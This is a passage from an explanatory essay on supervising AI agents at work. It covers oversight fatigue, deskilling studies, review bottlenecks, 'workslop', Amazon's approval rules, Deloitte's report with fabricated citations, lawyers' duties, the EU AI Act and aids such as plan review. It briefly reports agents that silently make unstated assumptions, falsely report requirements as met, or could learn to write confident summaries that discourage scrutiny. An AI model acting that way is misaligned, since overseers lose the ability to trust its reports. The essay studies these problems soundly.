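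The 14% includes anyone who said they had ever felt this way, even for one afternoon. The researchers define the condition as fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI, so respondents had to judge the cause themselves. People who oversee several agents may also have more work and longer hours than their colleagues. Search Engine Journal notes that the productivity benefit in the survey peaked at three tools. This is unrelated to the three agents in the fan-out example, since one tool can run many agents.

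An article in the journal *Occupational Medicine*, by researchers from Imperial College London and Microsoft, argues that employers could easily miss this work because logs record an agent's running time but not the supervisor's effort. According to The News International's *AI at work may create new psychological demands for employees, study warns*, the article warns that errors will become harder to detect as AI improves, which could add to the stress of the people responsible for finding them. It recommends that organisations measure the demands of supervising AI and write them into job roles. For the marketing manager, that might mean setting aside an hour to check each forecast and limiting how many other agents she runs during that time.

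## What supervising does to the supervisor's skill

Setting aside an hour to check a forecast helps only if the person knows how to check it. Many researchers worry that people who supervise AI will gradually lose this ability. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Checking an agent's work takes skill at the task.
2. People gain and keep that skill mainly by doing the task.
3. People who delegate the task do it less.
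4. So the longer they delegate, the worse they get at checking.

Bainbridge argued much the same about plant operators in 1983. The most debatable claim is that skill depends on doing the task, since people also learn by reading, asking questions and correcting other people's work. Experts may lose their skill, while beginners may never gain it. The coffee company's marketing manager never knew how to build a forecast and wasn't going to learn, so her checking is weak from the start.

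### Experts who practise less

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the most visible harm AI can do to a learner. It also considers this harm the easiest to reverse, because people can resume the practice they gave up. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which catalogues the risks of workplace agents, calls the same loss slow and largely invisible. Both may be right, because the loss is visible only if somebody measures how people perform without AI. Hospitals often do this for colonoscopies, but the coffee company has no record of how good its staff's judgment is.

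The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

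Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But the clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

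Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it. If they had been less careful only on days without AI, the rate on days with AI should not have been affected. Either they became less careful on both kinds of day, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, explains part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

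Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. These results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points between the first period and the last. AI did not improve these doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

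Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary decline would reassure someone who gives up AI, but most people who supervise agents use them every day. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the Polish result.

Polyp detectors are neither agents nor assistants, and the doctor still carries out the whole procedure. The closest evidence on experts who use agents comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Most of their Claude use was through the agent Claude Code. Many said they could now do a wider range of work. For example, back-end engineers were building user interfaces.

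Some also noticed that they were learning less. One explained that debugging by hand means reading a lot of code that doesn't help with the problem but shows how the system works, whereas Claude goes straight to the fault. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to oversee Claude safely than about losing the ability to code alone.

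Nobody tested these engineers' skills, their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, so in August 2025 they were probably still getting plenty of practice. That may have changed since, because the average number of actions Claude Code took in a row without human input had already risen from about 10 to 21 in the six months before the survey.

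### Beginners who learn with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can keep people from gaining a skill. Both researchers work at Anthropic, which has little commercial reason to want that result. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups. Most had years of experience, but none had used Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One group had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the other had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

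The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on debugging (working out why code fails), which is probably the tested skill closest to checking. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

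Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
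| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that AI does little harm to learning if people keep thinking. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Comparing them with everyone who worked without AI may understate the harm to learning, because that group also included less interested people.

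The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show what people would have remembered a month later, or whether those who had AI would have caught up with more practice. The study also tested an assistant rather than an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because they require less thought from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate websites in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend their website without the agent. The agent's users did little better overall at this, even though they started with better code. Among people whose first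 websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their own sites less well. Students who pasted the instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically also understood their sites less well. Most students preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding less.

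This experiment measured whether people understood one program, not whether they became better programmers. Students also answered most of the questions from memory, whereas a supervisor can open the code. Students who used the agent did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the website would change if a given piece of code changed, which is arguably the closest of the four to checking an agent's work. So the experiment shows that people who delegate know less about the result, but it's weaker evidence that they would be worse at finding its faults.

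Other studies of beginners are more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who had learned with an AI code generator did as well without it as those who had learned by hand, and still did a week later. The AI group had also modified code by hand during training, so the AI hadn't replaced all of their practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI polyp detection later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

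Over longer periods, the effect may depend on whether AI replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested they were replacing practice with AI generally improved more slowly. This didn't hold for people who had qualified for elite competitions that ban AI, perhaps because those competitions select people who keep practising. The users who improved more slowly may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

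In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters said they had used AI to learn new skills, while some junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of their job without it.

### Outsiders who never had the skill

An outsider has no skill at the task to lose, and supervising might teach her some. The BCG consultants who did data science with ChatGPT were no better at technical questions afterwards, but they had spent only a few hours on it. Someone who supervises a forecast every month for a year might learn much more, especially if she asks the agent why it made its choices. If she never learns about leakage, she is no worse off than before she had the agent, but the company may be worse off if it would otherwise have hired an analyst.

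Outsiders can still lose skill in their own field. The marketing manager's best chance of catching the worthless forecast came from knowing when the vouchers went out. If she also delegates the voucher campaigns, she may lose track of such details and become worse at checking both forecasts and campaigns.

### Whether overseeing does the damage

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design damages the abilities that oversight relies on. In their account, agents produce more than people can read and ask for so many approvals that people stop paying attention. Because the agent does the thinking, people also get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing when something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also fear that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

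The evidence that attention declines is fairly good. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed more of the dangerous commands late in a session. But unlike lost expertise, attention may recover after a night's sleep.

There is much less evidence that supervising agents erodes expertise. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Balepur and colleagues' experiment supports the claim more directly, but it lasted only a couple of hours. Nobody appears to have followed supervisors for months and measured how many of an agent's faults they catch, so the feedback loop remains a plausible prediction.

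People lose skill because they stop doing the task, so the slogan also gets the cause wrong. Someone can oversee an agent and still do the task. A programmer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes her own in the afternoon may lose no skill. Mitchell and colleagues seem to agree, since they propose that supervisors regularly do the task without AI.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but fast improvement also helps the supervisor, because a better agent leaves fewer faults to catch.

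Weaker checking doesn't have to mean worse work if the agent improves enough. When a checker goes from catching 80% of faulty work to catching 40%, and her false-alarm rate doesn't change, the share of accepted work that is faulty stays the same if the agent's error rate falls from 20% to about 7.7%. The danger is greatest if people lose skill faster than agents improve, or if the faults agents still make are the most damaging ones.

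### Which skills are still needed

Some of Anthropic's engineers don't mind losing skills. They compare agents with earlier advances in programming, such as languages that manage memory automatically, a job programmers once had to do by hand. One engineer admitted to losing skills but said they could come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will return to the way it was.

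The comparison with programming languages is only partly convincing. Most programmers could forget how to manage memory because the languages do it reliably enough that they rarely have to check. An agent's choice of data for a forecast isn't yet that reliable. A skill becomes unnecessary when agents stop making the mistakes it helps people catch, or when there is another way to catch them. Supervisors may no longer need to remember the exact commands for building a forecast, but they still need to know that it must not use information from after a customer cancelled. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect remembering how to write each line of code to matter less, so they tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The people with AI did worse on these.

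Supervising may also teach new skills, such as writing clear instructions and recognising how agents tend to fail. Several Anthropic engineers said they learned faster with Claude, and one used it to get feedback on leadership. But these skills may not replace knowledge of the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, that knowledge helped programmers more than experience with agents did.

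Staying involved is the most promising way to keep learning, and it added little time in the Trio experiment. People who used the assistant in ways associated with good quiz scores took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 minutes for those who had it write everything. Staying involved may take much longer with an agent that does a week's work in 40 minutes, because understanding all of its choices could take most of a day. Some of Anthropic's engineers therefore keep their skills by occasionally doing by hand a task they know Claude could do. The marketing manager can do this with adverts, but she would have to learn forecasting before she could practise it.

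## Colleagues who check the work and people who answer for it

The coffee company's marketing manager can't find the fault in her forecast, so somebody else will have to. If the company hired a data analyst, the analyst would ask which information the forecast uses, see the voucher column and probably recognise the leakage within an hour. But if nobody shows the analyst the forecast, the fault may come out only months later, when finance asks why the offers didn't work.

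### When specialists review outsiders' work

Having a specialist check an agent's work can save a lot of time, but the savings shrink as people order more of it. Suppose the analyst needs 20 hours to build a forecast and two hours to review one built by an agent. At one forecast a month, the agent frees up 18 of the analyst's hours. But the manager and her colleagues can now order a forecast in two sentences, and if they order ten a month, reviewing them takes the analyst as long as building one used to. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes the same problem in open-source software, where contributions remain easy to produce but total review time grows with their number as long as a person has to check part of each one.

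The company may still be better off with ten reviewed forecasts than with one, as long as it needed the other nine. But the manager's time savings don't account for the analyst's two hours. Yang and Ma suggest that agents reduce the effort of coordinating people in different occupations, because one person can do work that used to pass between several. The reduction is smaller if the work goes back to a specialist for review. Yang and Ma's records end with the session, so they don't show whether that happens afterward.

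At the technology company that Berkeley researchers Ranganathan and Ye followed, product managers and designers began to write code. The engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted work, coached people who were new to programming, and finished changes that others had left half done. Much of this took place in chat threads and quick conversations at desks, so estimates of what AI saves could easily leave it out.

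Reviewing an outsider's work can also be harder than reviewing another specialist's. An experienced programmer can usually explain an odd choice, but the marketing manager can't tell the analyst why the forecast uses the voucher column. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a study of open-source projects, warns that contributors can't always explain or defend code they got from ChatGPT. It advises projects to rely less on automated quality checks when people with little or no programming expertise submit such code. One reviewer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

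Senior staff have a similar complaint about juniors in their own occupation. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on junior engineers who send colleagues huge, untested changes and expect code review to deal with the rest. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), peripheral contributors to a project were more likely than its core developers to merge an agent's changes without running automated checks. Peripheral contributors may be experienced programmers, but they presumably know less than core developers about what a change could break.

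### Finished-looking work passed to colleagues

People also receive poor work that nobody has asked them to check. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) uses "workslop" to mean low-effort AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In its 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 41% recalled a specific case of workslop that had affected their work, and 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

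Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who report to them and 16% from people above them. BetterUp, the coaching company where two of the three researchers work, reports that 54% of managers receive workslop, compared with 38.5% of other staff, possibly just because managers receive more documents.

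The survey has some weaknesses. Recipients often have to guess whether AI wrote a bad report, and people sent each other bad reports long before AI. It also covers AI-generated work in general, much of which probably came from assistants rather than agents. The most serious weakness for supervision is that the survey, like complaint rates, counts only work that somebody recognised as poor, so it would miss the marketing manager's forecast.

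Niederhoffer and colleagues blame management more than lazy employees. Respondents said they sent poor work mainly because they had too much to do, and 41% said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. People who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to produce workslop. But feeling competent does little to protect an outsider, since most of the programmers who missed a hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were also confident.

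In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people who answered, 64% said the sender should read and verify the work before sending it. Only 22% said the sender should understand it well enough to judge it and answer for it. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention this may still agree with it.

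The two standards have very different consequences for outsiders. Under the looser one, the marketing manager can read her report, look up the customers and correct the spelling, and still pass on a worthless forecast. The stricter standard, which one respondent put as "If you don't understand it, don't share it," would stop her, but taken literally it would also rule out much of the useful work that outsiders delegate. She could instead tell the analyst that she has checked the names but can't judge the method. Respondents objected to a bare "please verify", which moves the job to the reader, but with a request like hers the analyst would know where to look.

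One legal specialist in the survey said a colleague had AI do a legal analysis and then used it to argue with them. Another specialist had written a document, which a co-worker summarised with AI before asking the specialist whether the summary was correct.

### More code, but not many more releases

If checking takes up much of the time that AI saves, organisations should produce far more drafts but only somewhat more finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, open a pull request to ask others to review the changes and merge them into the project, and eventually publish a new version as a release.

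The researchers compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a pull request. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using each tool.

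| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The 180% is the combined effect of all three kinds of tool, though Yang and Ma cite it as the effect of autonomous agents. Autonomous agents on their own add 34% to commits. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the agents' effect on releases, because these agents can't publish a release. The combined figures also add up results from different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and most of the agent users started in 2025.

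Developers who adopted new tools may have been starting a busy period anyway. To test for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker. Commits rose at first with both. The long-run effect was zero for the GitHub subscription and 23% for Docker, which may itself make programmers more productive. Interactive agents had a much larger effect than either product.

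Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers to fit the autocomplete results. With these numbers, doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 43%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 59%. Raising output further would take more human effort, or tools that replace some of it.

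Review could plausibly account for that effort. Autonomous agents increase pull requests by 72%, and somebody normally has to read a pull request before the project accepts it. But the study didn't measure how long reviews took or how many changes were waiting. People also have to decide what to build, then test and polish it, and any of these steps could be the bottleneck. Developers may also put more changes into each release, in which case counting releases understates what they finished. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people still do because AI is bad at them.

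Research on code review gives some support to the review explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. Some of these probably come from people working alone, who have no colleague to ask. When a colleague could have reviewed the change, skipping the review speeds up the release but leaves users to deal with any faults.

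Demirer and colleagues excluded tools aimed mainly at non-developers, such as Replit, so their results are little help in understanding how engineers cope with non-developers' code. Few people seem to use the extra software. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of these apps may be poor, or users may not have found them.

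### Senior approval at Amazon

A company can require a senior person to approve the work. Amazon reportedly planned such a rule in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its retail website in one week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wanted junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

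Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that during a 90-day "code safety reset", engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deploying them. Amazon's denial could be consistent with this if the two-review rule covered every change, whether or not it involved AI.

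In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A second reviewer who had worked there for years might have known that the wiki was out of date, but one who only read the proposed change might have found nothing wrong with it. Experienced reviewers may be harder to find at Amazon, which, as Roytburg notes, had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October, many of them middle managers.

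*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, in which AI agents approve most routine changes and people review only high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This would reduce the reviewers' workload. However, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* warns that a reviewing tool may repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code. Somebody also has to decide which changes are high-risk, and an outsider may not know that her own change is high-risk.

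### Errors found after delivery

When nobody inside the organisation catches an error, the client or the public may find it. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The Associated Press reported in October that the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that didn't exist. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The government said that the substance and the recommendations hadn't changed.

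Neither Deloitte nor the department had caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found up to 20 of them. The first one he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at his own university, on a subject outside her field. He had never heard of the book and thought its title sounded absurd. Anyone could have discovered with a library search that it didn't exist, but Rudge knew enough about the professor's work to be suspicious.

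The case is better evidence of how professionals check work than of how outsiders do, since Deloitte presumably had people who knew the subject. It also isn't clear how much of the report the AI wrote. The firm bore the financial cost of the failure, which seems right because it had sold the government its expertise. A company that sells a client an outsider's unchecked work is in much the same position, even if the employee who sent it didn't know anything was wrong.

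### Lawyers' duty to check

Lawyers have clearer rules than most office workers. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) warns that a lawyer who relies on AI output without appropriate verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, senior lawyers should also set rules for using AI in their firms and supervise the people who use it.

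Courts had already begun to enforce lawyers' duty to check what they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited court decisions that didn't exist. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. The colleague was responsible because he had signed the brief, even though he had never used ChatGPT for the case.

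A case before the High Court in London in June 2025 is even closer to delegation by an outsider. A man suing a bank did some of the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the cited cases didn't exist. The client apologised and took the blame, but the court found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on him for the accuracy of the research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. It said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research.

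This duty is workable partly because a lawyer knows where to look up a case and can do it in minutes. Checking whether the argument built on the case is sound takes longer, and a lawyer could get it wrong without anyone noticing. A lawyer who neglects the duty can also lose their licence. Forecasting which customers will cancel a coffee subscription requires no licence, so the marketing manager answers mainly to her employer, and her employer answers to anyone the forecast harms.

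### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it, and must remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

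These duties were due to apply to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even then, the rules on high-risk systems won't cover most of what office workers delegate. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and hardly at all on how difficult the task is or how little the user knows about it. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include ranking coffee customers for a discount or drafting a supplier contract, although a bad contract could ruin a small company. If the manager had the same agent rank job applicants, the rules would probably apply. Her company might even take on the maker's duties for putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk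 use.

Companies could voluntarily apply the Article 26 standard to other work, but they would often struggle to find one person who meets it. At the coffee company, the manager has the authority to stop the campaign but needs the analyst, who may not have that authority, to judge the forecast. The company would have to let the analyst block the offers or make the manager wait for the analyst's approval.

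### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worried that companies would keep people in charge of automated systems mainly so that somebody could take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can protect a technological system in the same way, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on operators who believed a valve was closed when it had stuck open. The light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

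An approval prompt can put an office worker in a similar position. The marketing manager approved the plan that included the voucher column. If the company investigates, it will find a record of her approval. But the agent's maker decided how to present the plan, and the company gave her the agent without training or anyone to ask. Blaming her would change neither decision, and the next manager would probably approve the same plan.

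The usual reply is that somebody has to answer for the work, and software can't. An agent can't pay damages or lose its job. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline compensate him. Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft staff about AI co-workers. In 59% of the explanations for their ratings of qualities such as ownership, staff said that accountability had to stay with people. Naming the person responsible also helps in practice, because otherwise the manager may assume that the analyst checked the forecast while the analyst assumes that the manager did.

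Many open-source projects have adopted rules of this kind. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes policies that require contributors to be able to explain, revise and maintain AI-generated code. One project, CloudNativePG, never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. The paper distinguishes this accountability from blame, since the aim is for reviewers always to have a person who can answer their questions. These rules help most before anyone accepts the work, because they give contributors a reason not to submit changes they can't explain. If a change has already caused damage, the named contributor is also the easiest person to blame.

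Elish's argument also fits the marketing manager less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island. They had to act quickly on misleading information, whereas she had a week and could have decided not to use the forecast. She lacked knowledge more than control. If she knew she couldn't judge the forecast but told her boss it was sound, she deserves some of the blame. It would be much less fair to blame her for not having heard of leakage, especially if the company told its staff to do their own analysis with agents.

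Sign-off rules can shift the same problem to senior staff. A senior engineer who has two hours a day to approve 40 AI-assisted changes can spend three minutes on each. The engineer has the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, but can't properly read a long change in that time. If one of the changes takes down the website, the record will identify the engineer who approved it but probably not whoever set the two-hour limit.

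## Ways to help people check work outside their expertise

A reviewer with three minutes per change can't make up for an outsider's lack of knowledge, so researchers and developers have looked for other aids. Some supply the missing knowledge, and others help the outsider use what she already knows. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues compiled a long list of these aids, from planted errors to enforced breaks. They recommend combining several but didn't test any.

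An aid can make checking faster or more pleasant without helping people find more faults. An aid that only makes people more confident may do harm, because they will rely more on faulty work. The table therefore separates each aid's effect on how many faults people find from its other effects.

| Aid | Effect on faults caught | Other effects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a plan first | No consistent gain | More mental effort | Minutes before each run |
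| Showing assumptions and sources | No gain in a small test | Faster checks, more confidence | About four minutes for a short task |
| Tests and fixed rules | Large for the faults they cover | Fewer interruptions | Hours to write, then little |
| A second AI as checker | From none to nearly all, depending on the design | Repeated checks are cheap | Minutes to use, weeks to design well |
| Review by a specialist | Untested for outsiders' delegated work | Delay | Two hours per forecast in the coffee example |
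| Training and study guides | Untested | Possibly better exam results | Nine hours over three days in one trial |
| Limits on delegation | Untested | Delay | Depends on who has to approve |

### Agreeing on a plan before the run

An agent can write out its planned steps for the person to edit or approve. In the September 2026 framework by Park and colleagues, planning is the first of seven stages of supervising a coding agent. The others are monitoring, waiting, reviewing, telling the agent what to correct, fixing things by hand, and saving lessons for future runs. When Park and colleagues applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads, they found developers putting more effort into plans to reduce later monitoring and correction. Some had the agent interview them until nothing was unclear. Others had one company's model criticise a plan written by another company's model.

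These developers could recognise a bad plan, and even for them the benefit is only self-reported. Park and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether more planning reduces later corrections.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested how well ordinary people judge an agent's plans. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a repair. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Other participants could edit the plans, but this didn't make them better judges. Their edits slightly improved one flawed plan, from 2 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and made all three sound plans worse, from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

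One of the flawed plans put two currency exchanges into a single step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The plan read well because it covered everything the user had asked for, and most people trusted it even though a tutorial had explained the rule. The agent never completed the task when people could not edit the plan, and it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time when they could. The agent ran on GPT-3.5. Current models would write better plans, but there is little reason to think people have become better at spotting bad ones.

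The marketing manager would miss the voucher column in the same way, because it looks harmless in a list of 31 columns. She could help more if the agent's plan included questions about her business, such as when staff fill in each column. She could then explain that the voucher goes out after a customer cancels, and the agent could leave that column out. Going through all 31 columns might take her 20 minutes. She would be answering questions about vouchers, which she understands, rather than approving an unfamiliar forecasting method.

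Mitchell and colleagues also suggest interrupting important approvals with a question, such as what assumption the approval depends on. An outsider may be unable to answer, which would at least show her that she needs help, unless she types something plausible just to dismiss the question.

### Showing assumptions, sources and intermediate steps

An agent can present its result with a list of the requirements it met and the assumptions it made, each linked to the evidence, instead of a long record of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* developed such a display for an agent that searches the web. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. When it couldn't find the youth price, it often estimated one, and only half of the people whose agent did this noticed. A list of assumptions should make that sort of choice easy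 to see.

In the final test, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. They averaged 221 seconds per answer with the new display and 233 with the old one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one.

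The published averages imply that this small gain came from accepting two more sound answers, not from catching more errors. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale). With only 24 wrong answers per display, the test could have missed a moderate improvement in catching errors, but the evidence so far supports only a gain in speed and confidence.

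The researchers built the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The coffee forecast would have a similar problem. A line reading "assumes that staff recorded the voucher before the customer cancelled" would reveal the fault immediately, but an agent that knew to write this line would probably have left the column out.

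Lists of assumptions should work better for choices that the agent recognises as choices. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that reads an agent's run and shows decisions the user never specified. Sixteen people used it while an agent built a web application or made a video. They felt more involved and noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. They reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out what the suggestions meant. The marketing manager might learn from such a panel that the agent had counted customers who paused deliveries as having left, and she could correct that without knowing any statistics. None of these results shows that people caught more faults overall.

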